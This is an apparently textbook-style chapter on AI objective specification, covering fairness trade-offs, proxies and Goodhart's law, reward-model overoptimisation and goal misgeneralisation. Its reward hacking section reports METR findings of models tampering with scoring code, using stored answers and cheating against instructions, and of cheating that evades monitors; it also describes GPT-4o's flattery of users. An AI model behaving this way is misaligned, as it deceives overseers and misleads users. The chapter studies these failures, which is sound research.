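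Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be right. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people flagged as high-risk who reoffend. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders who were not flagged, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders who were flagged.

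In a group of N people, the tool correctly flags pN(1−FNR). For each correct flag there are (1−PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the number of false flags by the (1−p)N people who don't reoffend gives

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, they must have different false-positive rates.

| | Group with base rate 0.5 | Group with base rate 0.2 |
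|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders with a flag | 400 | 160 |
| Non-reoffenders with a flag | 100 | 40 |
| PPV | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| FNR | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| FPR | 0.20 | 0.05 |

A non-reoffender in the group with the higher base rate is four times as likely to be flagged as one in the other group. The tool could lower that group's false-positive rate to 0.05 by flagging only 25 of its 500 non-reoffenders. But then a flag would no longer indicate the same risk in both groups, because 94 per cent of flagged people in that group would reoffend, compared with 80 per cent in the other.

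In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants in Florida, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. If the tool had the same positive predictive value and false-negative rate for both groups, the identity implies that its false-positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The difference in reoffending rates therefore accounts for most of the disparity ProPublica reported, which was a factor of nearly two. The tool's lower false-negative rate for black defendants raises the ratio further. The reoffending rates may themselves be distorted, because records of reoffending depend on policing.

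Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores expressed as probabilities. They considered three conditions: each score is accurate within each group, reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and so do non-reoffenders. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, and they can nearly hold only if one of these is nearly true. The proof applies however the scores are produced, including by human judges.

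For hiring, another measure is whether equal shares of each group get the job. Chouldechova considers it well suited to employment, where the law may require it, but hard to justify for predicting crime. The tool in the table fails this test too, since it flags 50 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other.

A developer can still combine these measures into one function, such as a weighted sum of the differences between groups, and minimise it. The proofs show only that the differences can't all be zero. But statistical results can't settle how to weight the differences, because somebody has to decide which kind of unfairness is worse.

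### Combining people's aims

If several people have a say, their combined preferences may not be consistent even if each person's are. Suppose that a manager, an ethics officer and a lawyer rank three hiring plans:

- manager: A, B, C
- ethics officer: B, C, A
- lawyer: C, A, B

Suppose two of three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity, so no utility function can represent them.

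Adding up the members' utilities avoids the circle. Skalse and Abate compare their theorem about weighted sums to the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. In Harsanyi's theorem, if a group has a utility function and is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, and the units of each person's utility are arbitrary. If the lawyer expresses her preferences in numbers twice as large, she has twice the influence until somebody corrects for it.

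Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on work by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen to conclude that a coherent measure of social welfare requires a collective judgement about which values to pursue. Any such judgement will go against some people's values.

### What the objective leaves out

A single person with consistent aims may still be unable to write them all down. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase in the way. Suppose the robot gets 10 points for delivering the box and loses 0.1 points a second. Driving straight through the vase takes 10 seconds and going round it takes 12, so the robot scores 9.0 if it breaks the vase and 8.8 if it doesn't. Leaving the vase out of the objective has the same effect as giving it a value of zero, even though nobody chose that value.

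The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short-circuit a socket or damage a wall. It would be simpler to penalise all side effects at once, and Amodei and colleagues discuss why this is difficult:

- If the penalty is for any difference from the room's original state, the robot will also resist changes that other people make.
- If the comparison is with what would have happened had the robot done nothing, it may be unclear what "nothing" is. A robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it.
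- If the penalty is for having influence over the surroundings, a common measure of influence gives the wrong result. It counts how many different outcomes the robot can bring about, so a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts for very little. The robot might even break the vase to remove its own option of breaking it later.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) mentions a real case of a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, spreading the mess around the house. A flawed objective isn't always the cause of such accidents. Even if the designers had included a penalty for spreading faeces, the vacuum cleaner might have failed to recognise them.

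Contracts between people leave things out too. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a seller promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The contract doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or if the peas arrive rotten. The parties may not have thought of these possibilities, or may have found it too expensive to write them all down. They may also have left gaps on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or let a court decide when more is known.

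The pea contract works because law and custom supply the missing terms. Everyone understands that the buyer needn't pay for rotten peas. Likewise, a person asked to move a box doesn't need to be told to avoid the vase. A numerical reward has no such background, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard incomplete rewards as routine and largely unavoidable. They propose research on systems that can fill the gaps as people do. Developers now sometimes write objectives in ordinary prose and have a model judge the results, so the judging model has to fill the gaps.

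Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish this kind of incompleteness from uncertainty. An engineer who is unsure of a missile's position can calculate the likely size of the error, but a developer who has left something out of the objective can't do the same because she doesn't know what is missing.

### Does everyone already have a utility function?

One objection is that, by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, anyone whose choices are consistent already has a utility function, so the employer would only need to write hers down.

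The theorem does suggest a way to find the utilities. The best outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. For any other outcome, the employer considers a gamble between the best and the worst, and says what probability of the best would make the gamble exactly as good as that outcome. That probability is the outcome's utility. But if outcomes can differ in 30 yes-or-no respects, there are more than a billion of them, and at one question a second the interview would take 34 years. Thirty questions would be enough if each respect contributed separately to the total. In the hinge example, that assumption fails even with only two choices, because the value of each depends on the other.

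The employer's answers also have to be consistent, and psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have shown that people's choices often aren't. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goals are distinct from her behaviour in pursuing them, so irrational behaviour doesn't prove that the goals are irrational. This is a fair defence of the claim that a function exists, but it means that nobody can infer the function directly from the employer's past decisions, since some of them may have been mistakes.

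The algorithms for constructing rewards need the same information. Bowling and colleagues' algorithm takes the preferences as input, and for the hinge kind of task, Abel and colleagues' algorithm takes a list of acceptable policies. It is even easier to make one particular hiring policy optimal, by giving 1 point for the right decision about each applicant and 0 for any other. But the employer would first have to know the right decision in every case, and then she wouldn't need to train a model.

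## What happens when a stand-in objective is optimised

A developer who can't write down or record what she wants has to train on a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the real objective. In supervised learning the proxy is usually the label. Suppose two employers both want to find good employees, but one trains a model on supervisors' ratings and the other on sales figures. The first model will predict ratings and the second will predict sales, and this can happen even when the features and loss function are identical. Choosing a label therefore means choosing an objective, although it can look like a routine choice of data column.

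### Cost in place of need

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to select patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used products. They had access to its scores, inputs and objective, which outside researchers rarely see.

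The algorithm uses a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict their medical costs the next year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for its programme. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. The researchers linked the scores to diagnoses, laboratory results and costs for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

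The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients cost an average of $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia than White patients with the same score, so the gap didn't come only from the way doctors record diagnoses.

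The two findings are compatible because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the obstacles poor patients face even with insurance and Black patients' lower trust in the health system. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicts cost accurately will, on average, give Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients.

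The researchers simulated a fairer selection to estimate how many patients this affected. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups at the threshold were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

They also trained three new models in the same way, each with a different label, and looked at the 3 per cent of patients with the highest predictions from each.

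| Label | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer could defend any of these labels, and each model predicts the other outcomes reasonably well. Yet the choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Doctors' judgement made much less difference. The patients who enrolled were 19.2 per cent Black, and the share would have been 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

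When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its own data from 3,695,943 patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the data and the training process but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758, which is strong evidence that the label had caused most of the problem.

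The new label, a count of chronic conditions, is still a proxy. It misses illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed, and the sickest patients aren't necessarily the ones extra nursing would help most. Health systems assume they are because it is harder to find out who would benefit, which requires knowing what would happen to each patient with and without the programme.

### Selecting on noise

The errors in the cost score followed a pattern. Even when a proxy's errors are random, though, the options people choose with it can turn out worse than it predicted. This is one form of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording is the best known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version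 explains why this happens or how much harm it does, both of which depend on the kind of error.

Let v be the true value of an option, e the error in measuring it, and u = v + e the proxy score. Suppose that v and e are independent and normally distributed, and that both are centred on zero. Then

expected v given u = u · Var(v) / (Var(v) + Var(e))

For normal variables, the best prediction of v from u is a straight line through zero whose slope is the covariance of u and v divided by the variance of u. The error e is unrelated to the value v, so the covariance is Var(v) and the variance of u is Var(v) + Var(e).

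When value and error have equal variances, they have the same distribution, so a high score is as likely to come from one as from the other, and half of the apparent gain is real. The slope also equals the square of the correlation between score and value, so a correlation of 0.9 means that 81 per cent of the apparent gain is real.

Suppose engineers try out a number of designs and keep the one with the highest score. The true values have a standard deviation of 1, and so do the errors. With 100 designs, the winner's score averages 3.5 and its true value 1.8. With 10,000 designs, the score averages 5.4 and the value 2.7. The engineers are more and more disappointed, but the designs do get better. (Offline reinforcement learning overrates untried actions for the same reason.)

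#### Errors with heavy tails

Now suppose the score is exact for most designs, but one design in 1,000 triggers a bug in the scoring program that adds a random bonus of 100 to 1,000 points. The bug is unrelated to how good the design is.

| Designs tried | Winner's average true value with normal errors | Winner's average true value with the rare bug |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
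| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | about 0 |

With 100 designs, the bug probably doesn't occur and the engineers pick the best one. With 10,000, it occurs about ten times. The design with the largest bonus wins, so the winner is on average no better than a design picked at random. Checking the score beforehand might not have helped, because a developer who compared score and value for 200 designs would have an 82 per cent chance of finding that they matched perfectly.

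The rare bug behaves like a heavy-tailed error, one whose extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general result about the average value of options that score above a threshold, where the score is the value plus an independent error. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's, this average falls back to the average for all options as the threshold rises. The gain disappears because a very large sum of two heavy-tailed quantities usually comes from one enormous term rather than two fairly large ones, and here that term is the error. If the error's tail is light enough and the value has no upper limit, the average value grows without bound as the threshold rises.

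*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) estimates how selective people can be when they choose options by a stand-in score. For heavy-tailed errors, its results suggest that with a correlation of 0.9 between score and value, choosing fewer than about the top half of the options can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14 per cent, and choosing the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. Normally distributed errors allow much stricter selection. By the paper's approximation, a correlation of 0.99 would still leave a useful link between score and value among the top one in 50 billion options.

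So developers can't tell from the correlation they usually report whether a proxy is safe to optimise. They also need to know about the proxy's largest errors, which an ordinary sample may not contain.

These calculations assume that the error is independent of the value, and often it isn't. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors, and selecting harder on the score then makes the expected value fall without limit. Light-tailed errors don't guarantee safety either when error and value are linked. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption, and in one of its examples large errors tend to go with low values. In that example, a given large error comes with a lower value when the error's tail is lighter.

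### When a system acts on the proxy

Selection picks from existing options, but a system that acts can also produce new cases in which the old link between proxy and value no longer holds.

Suppose half of all calls to a helpline last less than five minutes. Staff solve the caller's problem in 80 per cent of these short calls and in 40 per cent of the longer ones, so the overall rate is 60 per cent. The company sees that staff solve more problems in short calls, so it installs an automated agent and rewards it for keeping calls under five minutes, expecting it to solve 80 per cent of problems overall. The agent learns to hang up just before the limit. It still solves 80 per cent of the problems that would have led to a short call, but none of the others, so the overall rate falls to 40 per cent.

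The correlation in the old records was real. Calls were short because the problem was easy or the staff member was good, but hanging up shortens a call without making the problem easier or the handling better. No one in the records had hung up on a caller, so when the agent optimises the proxy this way, it adds a distribution gap to the objective gap.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a similar effect in a very simple simulation of a recommendation system whose suggestions change its user's tastes. Optimising the stand-in measure eventually harmed the real goal. They think tests on fixed data sets have a major flaw, because such tests can't show how people will respond to the algorithm.

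### What people click and what they say they want

Social media companies rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, meaning actions such as clicking, sharing and replying. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including staying on a post for at least two minutes. Ranking this way treats engagement as a sign that someone wants to see a post. Economists distinguish such revealed preferences, which they infer from what people do, from stated preferences, which people report when asked.

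For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent posts from the accounts that person followed. Participants saw both sets in random order and answered questions about every post, including whether they wanted to see posts like it. The most recent posts serve as a baseline that already reflects each person's choice of whom to follow.

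| Outcome | Difference between algorithm and baseline, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political posts | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such posts, political posts | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm makes people spend more time on the platform, so it did what it was built to do. Users also said the posts it chose were slightly better overall. For political posts, however, it favoured those that drew more engagement but that users said they liked less. This isn't visible in the overall figure.

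A third ranking used the ten posts that each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's choices, but most of that reduction came from removing posts by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Stated preferences are therefore an imperfect proxy too, at least for anyone who wants people to hear opposing views. A variant that broke ties between equally wanted posts by favouring the less hostile ones avoided this problem and greatly reduced hostile content.

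The third ranking had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, so it is a weak test of what a platform could do. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. And the study covers a single moment, although ranking influences what people write. If writers had already learned to post angry messages because the algorithm favours such posts, the baseline contained some of that anger, and the algorithm's total effect is larger than the table suggests. However, the short-term changes in opinion may not last. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Guess and colleagues on Facebook and Instagram, which found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on users' political polarisation after up to three months.

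### Reward hacking

In reinforcement learning the proxy is the reward, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns more of it. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high score in a way its developers didn't want. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the classic example, an agent that achieved a high score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners without completing the course. In 2022, Pan and colleagues found that as agents became more capable, their true reward could drop suddenly while the reward they were trained on went up.

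The boat agent had no general knowledge of racing, so it couldn't have known what its designers intended. Current language models can usually describe what a user wants, but they may still do something else. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested models on programming and AI research tasks. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that several tried to raise their scores by interfering with the scoring code or finding stored answers instead of solving the problem.

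OpenAI's o3 engaged in reward hacking in 0.7 per cent of runs on the HCAST task set and about 30 per cent on RE-Bench, a rate more than 43 times as high. On one RE-Bench task it did so in every run. The model could see the whole scoring function in RE-Bench, which may explain the difference, but those tasks may also have been harder. METR thinks it may have missed many instances, because each of its two detection methods overlooked cases that the other caught.

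After one such run, METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time, though on some other tasks it consistently said it had done what the user wanted. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it. When METR presented the task as work that would help scientists and have real consequences, o3 still hacked the reward in 14 of 20 attempts.

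People who attempted the same tasks could earn more for better scores, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way. The comparison isn't quite fair, because there were simpler ways for people to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few people used them.

The models earned no reward for their scores in these tests, so METR infers that they had learned in training that such behaviour is rewarded and carried it over to similar tasks. On this view, the failure comes from a faulty objective, and good generalisation makes it worse by spreading the behaviour to new tasks.

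#### A score that depends on how cheating counts

Reward hacking also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon of two hours means that a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic software, and the estimate depended on how it scored the attempts that involved cheating.

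| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If an attempt exploits a fault in the test, counting it as a failure may underrate the model, which might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for finding the fault as if that were the skill being tested. Discarding such attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

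METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. Some of those results came from OpenAI, which also had the right to review and approve the report before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

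### When proxies work

Developers usually have no alternative to proxies, and a flawed proxy can still be useful. In the health-care study, the 3 per cent of patients with the highest predicted costs had 10.5 per cent of all active chronic conditions, three and a half times their share. Choosing patients at random would have served the sick much worse.

Some proxies guarantee a limit on how badly a model can do on the true objective, though few proxies for human aims do. Cross-entropy, for example, stands in for the error rate when a classifier is trained. A model that picks the wrong label must have given the right one a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy on that case is at least 0.69. An average cross-entropy of 0.07 therefore means an error rate of no more than about 10 per cent on the same cases, however strongly the cross-entropy has been optimised.

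Without one, it helps to optimise less. In the example of the rare bug, trying 100 designs gave a better result than trying 10,000. But the score doesn't show when to stop, because it keeps rising as the true value falls.

A proxy is also safer if the system can't change how the proxy relates to the value it stands for. Call length could remain a fair measure of a helpline's work as long as only the caller can hang up. Twitter's ranking lacks this protection because writers can see which posts do well and adapt.

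Developers can detect many failures with a second measurement whose errors are unrelated to those of the first. If the engineers measure the winner of 10,000 designs again and the new error is independent, its score will average 2.7, its true value, instead of 5.4. If they rerun the same faulty scoring program, the design may get the same bonus again. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the bias in the cost score because they had diagnoses and laboratory results that were not part of the label.

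Such a check can stop working if developers also train on it. METR warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR suggests using the monitor to find faults in the scoring function and then fixing them, though it admits this is harder.

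## Objectives learned from examples and judgements

People who can't write down what they want can often still recognise it. The employer who couldn't define a fair decision might easily say which of two decisions was fairer. Developers of language models collect such judgements on a large scale. They show people two answers to the same question, record which one each person prefers, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences. The reward model can then score any new answer, and its score becomes the formal objective. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

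Learning an objective also makes it vulnerable to unrepresentative data. The learned objective is itself a model fitted to offline data, so it can be badly wrong about kinds of answer that were missing from the comparisons it was trained on.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

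P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, the difference is 1, and the model predicts that people will prefer A 73 per cent of the time. With a difference of 3, it would predict 95 per cent. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. For the difference of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Training adjusts the scores to lower the average loss over the recorded comparisons.

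Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. The formula also gives the same scores for a close call as for a disagreement. The 73 per cent could mean that everyone slightly prefers A, or that 73 per cent of people strongly prefer A and the rest strongly prefer B.

### Searching beyond the records

Engineers face a simpler version of the problem when they want a better molecule, material or robot and can't afford many experiments. In offline design optimisation, they train a model on past designs and their measured performance, then search for the design with the highest predicted performance. *Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng et al., 2022) explains that this generally doesn't work without precautions, because the search finds unfamiliar designs whose performance the model overestimates.

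Suppose the strength of a board is 12r − 0.2r², where r is the percentage of resin, and a company has tested boards with 5 to 20 per cent resin. A straight line fits those records well, with a typical error of about 3.

| Resin | Predicted strength | True strength |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (the edge of the records) | 168 | 160 |
| 30% | 238 | 180 |
| 40% | 308 | 160 |
| 60% | 448 | 0 |

The best board has 30 per cent resin, so a search confined to the records would miss it. But the predicted strength keeps rising after the true strength starts to fall, and the records don't show where to stop. Trabucco and colleagues call this conflict between staying close to the data and going beyond it one of the core challenges of offline design. Going beyond the data is safer when each part of a design contributes separately to its performance. The records may then contain the best version of every part,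 though never all in one design, and a model that learns the separate contributions can combine the best parts.

Damani, Brookes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the training set*, measured the problem in a laboratory. They designed protein shells for a virus that gene therapies use to carry genetic material into cells. One model predicted whether a shell would assemble properly, and another predicted how well the virus would deliver its cargo. A search algorithm ran for 15 rounds from nine starting sequences, and the team tested about 5,000 designs, including some from every round. Predicted delivery rose from round to round, but so did the prediction error, although the delivery model had done well on held-out records. The assembly model had predicted that all the designs would assemble, yet most of the late ones didn't work.

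The team then trained a classifier to distinguish the new designs from the training records, as developers do to find importance weights. The odds it gave that a sequence was a new design rose with the prediction error, so they could serve as a warning of large errors. At some cut-offs, discarding the designs with the highest odds left a selection of 100 that included the best design tested. The team could identify those cut-offs because it had tested every design, but a company that wanted to avoid most of the tests would have to guess where to set the cut-off.

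Offline reinforcement learning has the same difficulty with untried actions, and *Data-Driven Offline Decision-Making via Invariant Representation Learning* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2022) treats the two as one problem. The researchers trained a model to rate designs far from the records as average, so the search has no reason to go there. A design algorithm can stay where its predictions are better because it chooses its own deployment distribution, unlike a hospital that adapts a model to new patients.

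### Over-optimising a reward model

When a language model is trained against a reward model, the designs are answers and the training is the search. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to measure the effects carefully. Human judgements of so many answers would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels, and then optimised language models against the smaller reward models.

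They used two methods. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. To measure how far either method had moved from the original language model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they differ. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers. With d for the square root of the divergence, these formulas fitted the results:

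true score with best-of-n = d(α − βd)

true score with reinforcement learning = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how fast errors in the reward model reduce it. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the true score under best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or the best of about 1,400 answers. It falls back to its starting level of zero at d = 5 and is negative after that. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

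Gao and colleagues think the true value falls mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the reward model might learn to favour length even where it no longer helps. In other experiments, they had seen optimised models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because with such errors harder selection still improves the true value.

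Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more comparisons both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a reward model was hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons brought a substantial gain, but training four times on the same ones brought none. A penalty on the KL divergence, a common precaution, only had the same effect as stopping early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

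They also calculated how much it helps to collect fresh comparisons as the language model changes, which is similar to asking an expert driver to label the situations a learner gets into. If the optimisation covers the same total distance in k rounds, each with a new reward model, the true score rises by an extra βd log k. With β = 0.2 and d = 2.5, four rounds would add about 0.7. They did not test the simplifying assumptions behind this result.

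Some methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimisation in these methods too, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. The formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these results well. Correcting for the length of answers did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

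#### How many comparisons are enough?

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the number of comparisons affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. In their simplified model, the true scores of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If developers have M comparisons and allow a KL divergence of K, the average gain in true score is at most

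σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Comparisons reveal nothing about answers outside them in this model, so the best that anyone can do is pick the best relevant answer among the 2M or fewer that appear in a comparison. The highest of N normal draws grows only like √(2 log N).

If σ is 1 and p is 0.01, then 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of up to 3.3, and a million allow up to 4.5. If K is only 3, the limit is 2.4 in both cases. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow with the logarithm of pM, because a smaller K wastes information and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

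They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward models, the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in the highest true score. Log M accounted for 99.0 per cent, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain, but M itself accounted for only 57 per cent. Using hundreds of times more comparisons therefore improves the score modestly.

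Both studies use a model in place of people, so they leave out another source of error, since people may choose an answer that only looks good. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people were using in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

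The update had introduced a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

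A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have a weight of 0.5, the honest answer scores higher in total, 1.25 to 1.15. At any weight above 0.75, the flattering answer scores higher, and training then strengthens flattery across all kinds of conversation.

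Offline evaluations before release generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific evaluation for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a weak check because, like the new reward signal, it largely measured whether people liked an answer at the time.

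OpenAI said it would now treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence came only from testers' impressions. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, evaluate sycophancy directly, and let volunteers try some updates early. It did not report the effect of the ratings separately from that of the other changes.

### One record, several goals

Developers can also learn an objective from what people do. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm searches for a reward that would make the demonstrated behaviour optimal or nearly optimal. However, many rewards fit any set of demonstrations.

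Suppose a commuter always drives the coast road, which takes 20 minutes and has a sea view, instead of the inland road, which takes 30 minutes and has no view. She may care about speed, the view or both, and a thousand such mornings fit all three explanations equally well. If roadworks lengthen the coastal trip to 40 minutes, a system that learned to value speed will go inland, while one that learned to value the view will stay on the coast road. One recorded morning with roadworks would reveal more about her preferences than another thousand without them. If she sometimes makes mistakes, even more explanations fit her choices.

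A system can learn the wrong goal for the same reason when its developers have written the reward correctly. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that keep their abilities in new conditions but use them for something else. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a formal definition. An agent trained on an objective U misgeneralises its goal if

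1. it behaves optimally for U under every training distribution, and
2. under new distributions it behaves optimally for some other objective and very badly for U.

The second condition excludes agents that simply stop working. Friedl and colleagues call a training environment ambiguous if the same policies are optimal for both objectives throughout training. They prove that a training method that could return any agent optimal in training could return one that misgeneralises, if the two objectives differ enough elsewhere. The proof doesn't show how likely this is, because real training methods are more likely to produce some agents than others. Langosco and colleagues expect them to favour goals that are simpler or that bring more frequent rewards.

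#### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on many different levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The reward was correct, but going right earned the same points as getting the coin in every training level. Similarly, a classifier can do as well on its training data by using a shortcut feature as by using the real one.

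An average score can hide this failure, because an agent that ignores the coin often runs into it anyway. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.1 per cent of levels, but a program that moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.5 per cent.

Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in a random place in some of the training levels. Doing so in just 2 per cent of them greatly reduced the failures, and larger shares helped more. The two goals earned different rewards in these levels, so the agent could learn which one to pursue. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of every level also worked, producing an agent that could find coins anywhere.

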